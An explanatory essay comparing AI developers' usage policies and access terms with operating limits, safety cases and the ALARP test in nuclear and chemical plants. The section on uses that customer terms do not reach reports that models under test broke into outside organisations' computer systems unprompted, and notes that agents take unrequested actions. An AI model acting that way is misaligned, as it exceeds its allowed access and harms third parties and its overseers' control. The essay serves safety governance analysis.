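# AI usage policies and access terms compared with operating limits in nuclear and process plants

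## What operating limits, usage policies and the ALARP test are

An operating limit restricts how people may run a hazardous plant, for example by setting a maximum temperature or a minimum number of working pumps. Engineers derive the limit from an analysis of what could go wrong, and staff check it while the plant runs. In the nuclear industry, a regulator can act against an operator who ignores it. A usage policy, which some AI developers call an acceptable-use policy, is a developer's published list of permitted and forbidden uses for its models. Access terms are the provisions in a contract or licence that set who may use a model, where, through which product and with which features.

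Operating limits and usage policies both restrict what people do with something that can cause harm, and either can be a premise in an argument that the thing is safe enough. The similarity may end there. The comparison matters most for frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, because their developers have begun to borrow a form of safety argument from the nuclear and chemical industries, where operating limits accompany the argument.

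### The safety case and its envelope

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a stated operating context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in the British nuclear industry to 1965. Railways and petrochemical installations adopted them later. In all three industries, a regulator commonly has to approve the safety case before granting a licence.

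*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, for example a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence, such as test results or expert judgement, supports the arguments. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, including who can access the model and how. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

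Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating so far on the decision to deploy, whereas safety engineers maintain a case from design to decommissioning. The criticism matters here because an operating limit applies after deployment, when nobody reviews the safety case daily, and keeps the plant within the conditions on which the case is based.

Those conditions make up the safe operating envelope, the range of conditions and uses within which the safety case holds. *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, a guide that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, gives the example of a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium canisters through built-in gloves. Too much plutonium too close together can start a nuclear chain reaction. If analysts can show that the box will safely hold four canisters but can't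 show this for five, the safety limit is four. If the work never needs more than one canister at a time, the rule for normal operation is one, and the plant must also have safety measures that stop a third from getting in.

A worker who brings in a second canister has broken the rule but is still some way from an accident. No one has claimed that even a fifth canister would set off a chain reaction. The envelope covers only the conditions that have been shown to be safe, and the danger may begin well outside it.

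### Three names for one thing

In Britain such a limit is called an operating rule. Licence Condition 23, one of the standard conditions of a nuclear site licence, requires the licensee to produce a safety case that identifies the limits and conditions needed to stay within the envelope. ONR counts any limit in the safety case as an operating rule, whether it is explicit or implicit and whether or not the licensee has labelled it as one.

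American nuclear operators work to technical specifications, a format for recording limits, the checks they need and the response to a breach. British operators adopted the format when they built Sizewell B, a reactor based on an American design, and later extended it to their gas-cooled reactors. ONR still treats the contents as operating rules.

The third name belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes safety standards for nuclear states. Its term is "operational limits and conditions", and IAEA's *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from 2022, lists five things that a set of them must contain:

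- safety limits, the ultimate boundary of safe conditions
- the settings at which protective systems cut in
- limits and conditions for normal operation
- surveillance and testing requirements
- statements of what staff must do when the plant deviates from normal operation

The IAEA includes the last two items, the check and the response, even though they are not limits in the everyday sense. A numerical limit would be incomplete without a way to tell whether the plant has exceeded it and instructions for what to do if it has.

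Chemical and other process plants similarly have safe upper and lower limits on quantities such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition. In the United States, the federal process safety management standard requires employers to record these limits and the consequences of going outside them.

ONR's guide sorts operating rules into several loose types, including physical parameters, equipment that must be available, and trip settings. A less obvious type, which matters a good deal for AI, keeps the safety case's assumptions true in practice, such as how often workers perform a certain task. For example, if the analysts assumed ten crane lifts a month, somebody has to make sure that workers don't perform forty.

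### ALARP and gross disproportion

A plant can stay within all its operating limits and still fail to meet British law's requirement that risks be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). ONR warns its inspectors that compliance with operating rules does not by itself show that risks are ALARP. The duty holder, whoever is legally responsible for the risk, must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Statutes generally use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, a primer by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for its new staff, treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal documents.

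The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a coal mine. The Coal Mines Act 1911 put an absolute duty on mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground passage that miners use to get about. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a charity's note on the case, explains, an owner in breach could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach. The court therefore had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant.

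The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. If the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so that the risk is insignificant beside it, the owner has discharged the duty. The owner bears the burden of showing this throughout. The court added, in a passage that HSE still cites, that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

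HSE teaches the test with two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five members of staff bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. Real decisions fall between these extremes. The duty holder must adopt the measure unless it can show that the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits, not merely greater than them.

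In symbols, let C be the cost of a safety measure, B the value of the harm that the measure would prevent, and D the disproportion factor, a number greater than 1. The duty holder must take the measure unless

C > D × B

In an invented example, an accident would cause £50 million of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. An interlock, a device that automatically blocks an unsafe step, would halve that chance and last ten years. It would prevent an average of £25,000 of harm a year, so B is £250,000, ignoring discounting. The interlock costs £600,000, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The operator must still fit it if the factor D is 3, because the threshold is then £750,000, but may refuse if D is 2, because the threshold is then £500,000.

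The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how large the factor D should be, and HSE has no algorithm for setting it. Inspectors judge each case, accept that D rises with the risk, and have used rules of thumb between 2 and 10.

ONR's October 2025 guide, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, treats the test as mainly qualitative despite the inequality, and bases it on two questions: what more could the duty holder do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it? A cost-benefit analysis can support the answer but is not sufficient on its own. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant. In most workplaces nobody does the analysis, because the regulator already recognises some established good practice as enough. A new technology may have no practice recognised as enough, in which case HSE expects the duty holder to follow whatever good practice exists and argue the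 rest from first principles. Operators of major-hazard chemical sites must make a similar demonstration under COMAH, the British regime for controlling major accident hazards, and HSE advises inspectors on it separately in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government in 2025, drew on this remark in recommending secondary legislation to replace the test with one of plain proportionality, taking account of the level of risk. Read literally, that would move D towards 1.

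The government responded on 13 March 2026. Minhinick reports in *Building our nuclear nation* that it accepted the principle of all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations but will not carry out every one as proposed. Anyone writing an ALARP argument for a British audience should therefore check which version of the test is in force. The structure of the argument stays the same either way, since a duty holder would still have to compare the cost of a measure with the risk it removes.

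### What AI developers forbid, and to whom

Hosted models run on the developer's own servers, and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface. Their developers publish usage policies that bind customers as part of the contract. OpenAI's policy of 29 October 2025 is short and consists mostly of prohibitions. Users may not use the company's services to develop weapons, break into other people's computer systems or promote self-harm, and they may not circumvent its safeguards. Some prohibitions are conditional, such as the one on offering tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The policy covers both individuals with ChatGPT accounts and businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. The main penalty for breaking it is loss of access.

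Anthropic's usage policy, in the version that took effect on 15 September 2025, has more layers. One set of standards applies to everybody and prohibits, among other things, work on biological or chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Another set applies to businesses that show the model's output to consumers in fields such as law, healthcare and employment. These businesses must have a qualified person review the output first and must disclose that they use AI. Anthropic reserves the right to throttle, suspend or terminate a violator's access. Its access terms also restrict who may become a customer. In September 2025 the company extended its regional restrictions to any firm that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it does not serve, including China.

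The developer of an open-weight model releases its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. Meta's community licence for Llama 4, dated April 2025, includes an acceptable-use policy that forbids military use, use in "nuclear industries or applications", the operation of critical infrastructure, and various crimes. The licence also sets access terms. A company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for separate permission. Meta granted individuals and companies based in the European Union no rights to the models in the family that handle images as well as text.

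If a licensee breaks the terms, Meta may terminate the licence, and the licensee must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta relies on the licensee to do this, because it has no account to suspend and cannot see what the model is asked to do on somebody else's hardware. Some other developers do not restrict what their models are used for. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which contains no such restriction.

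Developers revise usage policies often, and sometimes substantially, so a safety case that relies on one has to cite its version and date. Safety engineers call a prohibition in such a policy an administrative control, meaning a measure that works only if people follow a rule. A model that refuses a request, or a filter that blocks the answer, is an engineered control, which works whether or not the user intends to comply. A hosted service normally has both kinds of control, and it is easy to credit the written policy with preventing misuse that the filter blocked.

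### The assumption underneath

Buhl and colleagues sketch what the scope of a frontier AI safety case might contain. In their example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. The scope may also name uses that the case does not cover, such as medical diagnosis. They add in a footnote that the case may need to address how the developer will prevent those uses.

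That footnote matters because Buhl and colleagues expect it to become harder to show that a general-purpose model is safe for open-ended use as capabilities grow. They expect that developers may have to narrow the scope of their safety cases. A developer can declare a use out of scope in one sentence, but the declaration doesn't change what users do. In a nuclear plant, the licensee would turn such an assumption into an operating rule, with surveillance to check that it is met. An AI developer already has a usage policy and may be tempted to point to that instead.

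The ALARP test makes getting this wrong more serious, because B in the inequality depends on how people use the system. Suppose a developer is considering an expensive safeguard against one kind of misuse, but its safety case assumes that this misuse does not happen. On that assumption, the safeguard prevents almost no harm, so B is close to zero and nearly any cost counts as grossly disproportionate. The developer can then decline the safeguard and call the risk ALARP, and its reasoning is sound as long as people use the system as assumed.

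As of October 2026, no regulator requires a developer to make an ALARP case for a frontier model. ONR points out that the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 places general duties on every employer in Great Britain, for all matters of health and safety. A developer with British staff is therefore at least partly covered by the principle, but how far those duties extend to harm that users do with a model is unsettled. Feakins and colleagues find no established standards from which a developer could derive safety requirements, as a car maker or an aircraft builder can. They recommend that frontier developers use ALARP to decide how much remaining risk to accept, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made safety cases part of their own safety frameworks. Developers will therefore make these arguments even if no one requires them to. Each argument will cover only the uses it assumes,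 and a reviewer will have to ask what makes that assumption true.

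## Deriving limits on use from the safety analysis

Before engineers write a limit for a plant, they work out what would happen without it. They list possible faults, such as a pump stopping or a worker moving the wrong container, trace each one until it causes harm or ends without harm, and set the limits according to where harm begins. A rule that nobody derived this way may still be sensible, but engineers can't rely heavily on it in a safety case because no one knows how far from danger it keeps the plant.

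### Working back from the point of harm

Many British operating rules start from design basis analysis, the study of faults a plant must withstand. ONR advises its inspectors to consider focusing on these rules because the analysis covers the most significant faults. Other studies add to these rules. A probabilistic analysis, which estimates how often failures will coincide, may show how long a pump can safely be out of service. An analysis of severe accidents may show what staff would need if the main protection failed.

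The result is often a set of nested limits. The IAEA illustrates them with fuel cladding, the metal tubing that holds a reactor's fuel and keeps the radioactive material in. Cladding can fail if it gets too hot, so analysts set a maximum cladding temperature, called the safety limit, low enough to allow for uncertainties in their analysis. Operators in this example monitor the coolant temperature, so the analysts also work out which coolant temperature corresponds to the safety limit.

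The protection limit, the setting at which a safety system starts automatically, is below that temperature because the coolant keeps heating after it reaches the setting, until the safety system takes effect. The limit for normal operation is lower again, to give operators time to bring the temperature down themselves before the safety system acts, and an alarm sounds at a still lower temperature.

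In a simple case the arithmetic is short. Let L be the coolant temperature that corresponds to the safety limit, r the rate at which the worst fault heats the coolant, t the delay before the safety system takes effect, and u the largest likely measurement error. The highest acceptable protection setting, S, is then

S = L − (r × t) − u

In an invented example, the safety limit L is 340°C, the worst fault heats the coolant by 2°C a second, the safety system takes four seconds to work, and the thermometer may read 3°C too low. The safety system setting S is then 340 − 8 − 3, or 329°C. If a slower disturbance heats the coolant by 1°C a minute and operators need five minutes to respond, the limit for normal operation can be no higher than 324°C. A reviewer can check and dispute the reason for each gap between these limits.

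The limit for normal operation is also an input to the safety analysis. ONR expects analysts to assume that a fault begins with the plant already at that limit, and to show that the protection still works. If operators habitually run the plant beyond the limit, they are working in conditions where nobody has shown that the protection works.

### The glovebox in full

The same logic applies to the plutonium glovebox, but its limits are in whole canisters instead of degrees. The analysts work down from the safety limit of four canisters.

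| Canisters in the box | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Normal operation |
| 2 | Someone has broken the rule for normal operation, and safety measures must stop the number from rising further |
| 3 | The safety measures have failed, but the analysis shows that the box is still safe |
| 4 | The box is at the safety limit, the most that analysts have shown to be safe |
| 5 | Nobody has shown that the box is safe |

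The work never needs a second canister, so the wide margin between the normal limit and the safety limit does not hinder it. The protection limit is two because a worker may well bring in a second canister before taking out the first. Engineers have to plan for foreseeable mistakes like this, so the safety measures must still work after one has happened.

ONR would typically expect the licensee to give its highest grade of importance to the rule allowing one canister and to the measures that stop a third. The safety limit of four may get a lower grade, because the box would approach four canisters only after everything else had failed. Staff prevent the accident by keeping to the lower limits, which are also the ones they have the most control over.

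In a harder version of the example, which matters more for AI, the analysts can show that two canisters are safe but can't justify a third. The protection limit and the safety limit are then both two, so a single failure of the protective measures takes the box outside what anyone has shown to be safe. ONR allows this where wider margins aren't reasonably practicable, but the safety case must demonstrate that enough defence in depth remains, meaning successive layers of protection arranged so that one failure doesn't lead straight to an accident.

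Engineers can also build such a layer by limiting two quantities. A chain reaction depends partly on the mass of plutonium and the mass of moderator, a material such as water that slows neutrons and makes the reaction easier to sustain. If engineers limit each mass independently, an accident requires two separate mistakes.

### The golden thread

ONR uses the phrase "golden thread" for the link between a rule and the part of the safety case that produced it. Anyone reading the rule allowing one canister should be able to trace it back to the calculation for four. The IAEA asks for a written justification of every limit, available to operators, for example in the main control room. It also expects the operating organisation to draft the first set of limits with the plant's designers well before start-up, which leaves time for an independent assessment.

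Inspectors are supposed to notice when an operating rule has no basis in the safety analysis. ONR tells them to scrutinise rules that rest only on a management decision, and to challenge rules made for commercial targets or other purposes unrelated to safety. Because operators have to follow every rule, ONR wants no more than are necessary. It generally sees no need for operating rules to repeat statutory duties or forbid what the plant physically cannot do.

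The safety analysis also has to provide limits for every mode of operation. The IAEA includes start-up, power operation, shutting down, shutdown, maintenance, testing and refuelling in normal operation. A limit adequate in one mode may be wrong in another. For example, a reactor vessel at low temperature may need its pressure relief to open at a lower pressure, and the requirements for working equipment should be stricter at start-up than during power operation. According to ONR, even a permanently shut down reactor that no longer contains fuel needs some operating rules, because some of the hazard remains.

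Maintenance and testing need particular care because staff may disconnect protection to work on it, or deliberately run the plant in an unusual state. When physicists need to alter a limit to test a new reactor core, the IAEA wants at least as much assessment and approval as for a permanent change, even though the test is short.

### Where usage-policy clauses come from

Developers of AI models rarely describe their usage policies as the product of a fault analysis, and the content of the policies suggests other origins. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) read line by line the policies that 30 developers of large general-purpose models had in place in April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained six.

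Of the 30 policies, 26 explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, 21 prohibited child sexual abuse material or other harm to children, and only seven mentioned weapons. An analyst of catastrophic risk would not have put the most common restrictions first. Klyman infers that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. These counts exaggerate the gaps, because all 30 policies also prohibited illegal content in general, which would cover most work on weapons. In that case, though, a good part of each policy repeats users' existing legal duties.

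Klyman also found that developers of open-weight models listed an average of 24.5 prohibitions, compared with 20 for developers who didn't release their weights. One of his explanations is that open-weight developers often can't enforce the policy against individual users, so a long list adds little work for them. Plants have a reason to keep their lists short, because staff must follow every rule added.

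Some of the clauses are there because developers copied them. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, used Meta's Llama 2 licence. Klyman warns that reuse makes it less likely that anyone has considered each provision carefully. A later paper, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), is more positive about the convergence between licences and finds a community-driven consensus on the types of clause they need.

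Nuclear operators borrow from each other too. The IAEA's guide includes a sample list of items that plants generally set limits for, and ONR's inspectors consider whether a licensee's rules match good practice at comparable facilities. A shared list is a reasonable way to avoid omissions. But each plant must still base its own limits on an analysis of that plant and its surroundings, whereas a licence shared by 3,000 models can't have been based on a separate analysis of each model.

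In some cases, developers base engineering work on the usage policy. Klyman quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which says the company removed from the training data some content that violated its usage policies, then trained the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 wrongly treated harmless requests as violations of the company's policy. Using the policy as a specification for engineers is useful, but the safeguards may then also miss any hazard that the policy's drafters overlooked.

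A few clauses do resemble operating limits. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, prohibited customers from automatically posting its model's output anywhere that more than 100 people might see it. This is a numerical limit that a customer could check. An inspector would ask why it was set at 100 and what would happen if it were exceeded.

The clearest contrast with nuclear practice is that AI developers use their terms to restrict competitors. Sixteen of Klyman's 30 developers prohibited customers from using their models to build a competing service, and another six prohibited training other models on the output. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 6 November 2025, the consumer terms of five of the six AI services it examined still barred customers from training models on the output. DeepSeek was the exception.

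ONR's inspectors would challenge a rule against building a rival, because it protects the developer's market. A developer could reply that a model trained on another model's output may acquire its dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A safety case could include that argument, but a clause derived from it would forbid anyone from copying the dangerous abilities. A ban on competing services instead forbids harmless rivals and allows a dangerous copy that nobody sells.

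Later comparisons show that developers still disagree about what to prohibit. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) sorted the terms of five developers, collected in November 2025, into 15 categories. These are much broader than Klyman's, so the two counts don't show whether policies have grown. All five developers prohibited illegal activities and abuse of their platforms. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek had clauses specifically against compromising computer systems or networks, while Google and xAI did not. Only Anthropic had a clause specifically against compromising critical infrastructure.

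*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the restrictions on five open-weight model families: Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. All five sets of restrictions forbid harm or infringement, breaches of the law, and deceit, but they otherwise differ. Qwen's model cards, which accompany the models and describe them to users, do not mention Qwen's usage policy, and the licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Someone who downloads the model and reads everything that comes with it might never learn that the policy exists.

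Pandit and colleagues also found that all six services listed prohibited inputs and outputs, but none stated which were exclusively permitted or confined the service to a particular scope. The terms therefore permit any use that nobody thought to forbid, including uses that no one has analysed. A plant's operator, by contrast, has to stay within the safe operating envelope, which covers only what analysts have shown to be safe, until someone extends the analysis.

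Developers have good reason not to have a complete list of safe uses. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. But this difficulty doesn't justify treating the list of forbidden uses as though it marked the boundary of safe use.

### What AI safety cases assume about use

Buhl and colleagues put a safety case's assumptions in its scope, alongside the access conditions and the excluded uses. The developer also uses the scope to state which changes the case already covers and which would require a new one. The scope might also include an expiry date, or an assumption that a safeguard will resist jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).

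The capability assumption in the sketch comes closest to an operating limit. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for a certain amount of further training. This allowance works as a margin. Once the model has used it up, the argument expires and the developer must prepare a new safety case. The sketch covers use only with an access rule and a monitoring arrangement, and contains no estimate of how much misuse could occur before the argument failed.

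The omission does little damage in that sketch because the safety case relies on what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument: the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. If that is true, it hardly matters who uses the model or why. Once a model becomes capable of the harm in question, the argument fails, and the developer must argue instead from safeguards, from the model's own reliability or from the way people will use it. The new safety case may then depend heavily on an assumption about use that barely mattered in the old one, with the same wording and no further analysis to support it.

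### Uses that customer terms do not reach

Customer terms bind only customers, so they don't cover some of the riskiest ways of running a model, such as use by the developer's own employees. Employees may use a new model for months before any customer does, and they don't have to accept the customer terms. The company can bind them through employment contracts and internal rules, but a safety case that relies on these separate documents has to cite them. Buhl and colleagues note that developers can also use safety cases for decisions about internal deployment.

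Testing is a second mode with its own hazards. Testers deliberately ask for what the usage policy forbids, and they may switch safeguards off to find out the worst the model can do. In AI, this is the closest equivalent to plant maintenance with the protection disconnected. The terms restrict testing by outsiders. Davidson and colleagues argue that they prohibit independent researchers from trying to break a model's safeguards, even to expose weaknesses, and Klyman cites a study of seven major developers which found that none gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. The customer terms don't cover a developer's own tests on models with fewer safeguards.

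The terms are weaker still against actions that a model takes unprompted. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, may do something along the way that nobody requested. Klyman distinguishes usage policies, which apply to what users do, from model behaviour policies, which apply to what the model does. The consumer terms that Pandit and colleagues examined made users alone responsible for ensuring that outputs met the rules, although users had little control over how the model produced those outputs. A contract can settle who pays for an action afterwards, but it cannot prevent one that the customer neither wanted nor foresaw.

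In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into computer systems belonging to outside organisations. No customer had requested the intrusions, so they would have happened even if every customer had complied with the usage policies. By the standard the IAEA applies to reactors, a developer would need limits for the test itself, derived from an analysis of what the model could do if its safeguards were off and it had a way out of the test environment.

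### A hosted model with strong cyber capability

Suppose a developer hosts a model that can find flaws in software, write code to exploit them and carry out multi-step attacks. Anyone with a paid account can use it through a programming interface. Many customers are security testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. This work is legitimate because the system's owner has agreed to it.

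The developer can't use an inability argument, because the model can break into computer systems. The safety case instead assumes that customers will use the model for security testing only on systems they are authorised to test. The usage policy has a matching clause that forbids security testing on any other system.

A fault analysis would begin with the ways in which this assumption could fail.

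| How the assumption fails | Whether the clause helps |
|---|---|
| A customer lies about having permission | The clause forbids it, and the customer ignores the clause |
| An honest customer mistakes the boundary, for example on a server shared with another company | The clause forbids it, but the customer thinks that they are complying |
| A thief takes over the account of an authorised tester | The clause binds the account holder, and the thief has agreed to nothing |
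| The model moves unprompted from an authorised system to a connected one | The customer didn't ask for the action and may not know of it |
| The developer's staff test the model and it reaches an outside system | The clause doesn't apply to them |

The clause reduces the risk because some customers who would otherwise have tested a system without permission will read it and decide not to. The size of the reduction has to be estimated. But nearly every fault in the table would still happen with the clause in place.

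The next step would be to set the three limits, as the analysts did for the glovebox. The quantity to limit would be the number of systems that the model enters without the owner's permission. In normal operation this should be zero. The developer has not analysed any number above zero, so the safety limit is also zero, and so is the protection limit, which must lie between the other two. This leaves less room than the harder version of the glovebox, in which one canister was still normal and a second was still safe, and ONR would want to see what other layers of defence remained.

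The developer could fairly object that one break-in is far from a catastrophe. An intrusion into a florist's website won't kill 1,000 people, the threshold in the example from Buhl and colleagues. If analysts did the missing work of showing that certain kinds of intrusion can't escalate, the safety limit would rise above zero and leave room for a real margin. They would probably have to stop using a simple count of intrusions, because it gives a break-in at a florist the same weight as one at a hospital.

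The developer could also create a margin by allowing testing only on isolated copies of a customer's systems, so that the first mistake would damage a copy. In the glovebox, the equivalent margin did not hinder the work, because nobody needed a second canister. But security testers often need to work on the live system, and a developer that refused them would lose some of the benefit it built the model to provide.

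## Writing a limit so that compliance can be checked

The developer's limit in the cyber example is that the model should not enter any system without the owner's permission. Many nuclear operators would write such a limit as one entry in a technical specification, together with when it applies, how staff check it and what they do if the plant exceeds it.

### The parts of an entry

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36), a rule from 1968, requires every American licence to operate a reactor to include technical specifications derived from the plant's safety analysis. The main categories overlap with the IAEA's list and include safety limits, protection settings, surveillance requirements and limiting conditions for operation, which set the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires. The American rule adds design features, such as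 materials and layout, that would significantly affect safety if altered, and administrative controls, such as record-keeping, review and reporting.

If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operator must shut it down and wait for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to authorise a restart. If the operator fails to meet a limiting condition for operation, it must either shut the reactor down or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit. The NRC requires a limiting condition for, among other things, any operating restriction that is a starting assumption in the accident analysis. An AI developer's assumption about who uses a model, and for what, can serve the same purpose in the model's safety case.

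The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2021) contains model entries that become binding when a plant's licence includes them. One of the shortest covers the pool where a plant stores its used fuel.

| Field | Entry for the fuel pool |
|---|---|
| Limit | At least 23 feet of water above the used fuel in the storage racks |
| Applicability | While anyone is moving used fuel in the pool |
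| Condition (a way of failing to meet the limit) | The water level is too low |
| Required action | Stop moving used fuel |
| Completion time | Immediately |
| Surveillance | Check that the water is at least 23 feet deep above the fuel |
| Frequency | Every seven days, or at an interval set under the plant's own control programme |

If a crew dropped a fuel assembly and broke it, the pool water would trap much of the radioactive iodine that escaped. This accident can happen only while fuel is moving, so the limit applies only then. The required action is to stop moving fuel, and the entry contains nothing about refilling the pool. Once the crew has stopped, the limit no longer applies. Staff can therefore always return to a safe state by stopping the activity, even if they don't yet know why the water is low.

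The NRC defines "immediately" as without delay and in a controlled manner, so a crew with an assembly hanging from the crane can put it down safely first. A low water level could go unnoticed for days between weekly checks, but staff who notice it can't wait for the next check, because the NRC treats a known failure as a failed check.

The entry does not include the reason for the 23-foot figure. The operator must submit the reasons for its specifications with the licence application, but those reasons are not part of the specifications. In *Control of Operations in the Nuclear Industry*, Trimble (2004), a British nuclear inspector, recommended putting a short commentary beside each rule so that operators understand its purpose.

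### How long a plant may run outside a limit

The fuel pool entry allows no delay, but operators often have hours or days to repair equipment. ONR illustrates this with a reactor that normally needs all four of its emergency feed pumps.

| Pumps available | What a technical specification might allow |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | Normal operation |
| 3 of 4 | Operation for perhaps 24 hours during planned maintenance, possibly at reduced power or with extra checks on other systems |
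| 2 of 4 | Operation for a shorter time under further conditions, with a window for returning to a safer state |
| Still 2 of 4 when the window closes | Controlled shutdown |

A stricter rule would require a shutdown as soon as one pump was missing. ONR's reason for allowing some delay is that shutting down a reactor has risks of its own, because it disturbs the plant and adds to the operators' workload. Let S be the risk from one shutdown and a the extra risk from each hour of running without the pump. Waiting for a repair is safer than shutting down at once if the repair takes less than

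T = S ÷ a

In an invented example, a shutdown has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident, and running with three pumps adds a chance of one in 50 million per hour. The added risk equals the shutdown risk after 50 hours, so T is 50 hours. If running with two pumps adds one in 5 million per hour, T is five hours. The IAEA advises operators to set shorter times than this kind of calculation gives, so 24 hours would be a sensible limit for three pumps.

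The time allowed normally starts when a senior operator on shift determines that the plant has failed to meet the limit. It doesn't restart if a second pump fails. NRC points out a loophole when one entry covers two kinds of equipment, each with its own time allowance. Staff could repair one just as the other broke down, and alternate indefinitely without meeting the limit. NRC's *Auxiliary Feedwater (AFW) System*, an entry for an American plant with three sets of backup feedwater equipment, shows one way to close it. Staff generally have 72 hours to restore a set that is out of service, but also no more than ten days from when they first found that the plant had failed to meet the limit, even if other equipment has broken down since.

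AI developers face a similar trade-off. If a developer wrongly suspends a company's security team while the team is fighting off an intruder, the suspension does harm, so S is not zero. A graded response therefore makes sense for a model too. Anthropic's right to throttle, suspend or terminate access is a first step towards one, but a technical specification would commit the company to a particular action within a particular time.

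### The looser version for process plants

Chemical plants in the United States follow a less detailed format. Paragraph (f) of the federal regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) requires written operating procedures that cover the operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and the steps for correcting or avoiding deviations.

A hypothetical procedure for a reaction vessel gives a maximum temperature of 80°C. It includes a warning that the reaction can run out of control above that temperature, and instructions for the operator to shut the feed valve and turn the cooling up to full. The employer must also write steps for each phase of operation, including start-up and temporary operations, and must specify when an emergency shutdown is necessary and which qualified operators are responsible for it. It must certify every year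 that the procedures are current and accurate.

Paragraph (f) doesn't require a completion time or a surveillance interval for each limit. In its guidance, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency that enforces the standard, asks for a qualitative estimate of the consequences of a deviation, so the employer doesn't have to calculate them precisely.

A developer that finds the nuclear format too demanding could start with the chemical one, but its usage policy would still need new material. Usage policies usually describe what will happen to the customer after a violation, such as losing the account, while the chemical format describes what will happen in the vessel if a limit is exceeded. A developer following the chemical format would explain what harm a forbidden use can lead to and how quickly, and would give its own staff the steps for stopping it.

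### The tests of a sound rule

Whichever format an operator uses, someone has to judge whether the wording works. ONR gives its inspectors a set of tests for this. The most useful ones for a usage policy are these:

- The rule is a limit and not an instruction. "No more than one canister in the glovebox" is a limit, whereas the procedure for moving canisters in and out is an instruction and belongs in a separate document.
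- Staff can measure the quantity. Analysts may care about the flow of heat at the surface of the fuel, but the rule should use temperatures and pressures that operators can read.
- The wording is unambiguous. ONR warns against qualifiers such as "approximately".
- The rule is simple. A nuclear chain reaction depends on enrichment, mass, arrangement and more, but the rule can just allow one container of a certain type in the box.
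- The response is practicable. The safety case has evidence that people and equipment can do what the rule requires in the time allowed.
- The rule is robust to measurement error. If an instrument drifts or a reading arrives late, the plant should not appear to comply while it is really in breach.

Meta's Llama 4 policy forbids use in "nuclear industries or applications". This is a simple limit, but it is ambiguous, because a reader can't tell whether it covers scheduling canteen staff at a power station or scanning hospital patients with radioactive tracers. A licensee could ask Meta what the words mean and then comply. Meta has no way to measure compliance, because the model runs on other people's computers, so the tests for practicable response and measurement error can't be applied.

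OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". "Appropriate" is harder to check than "approximately", which at least comes with a number. One lawyer might read every letter before it goes out, while another might approve a template once a year, and both could claim to comply. OpenAI can see the advice but can't see what the lawyer did. Better drafting would help a good deal here. The clause could require a named, licensed lawyer to record approval of any tailored legal advice before it reaches a client. The customer could then check its own records, and OpenAI could ask to see a sample.

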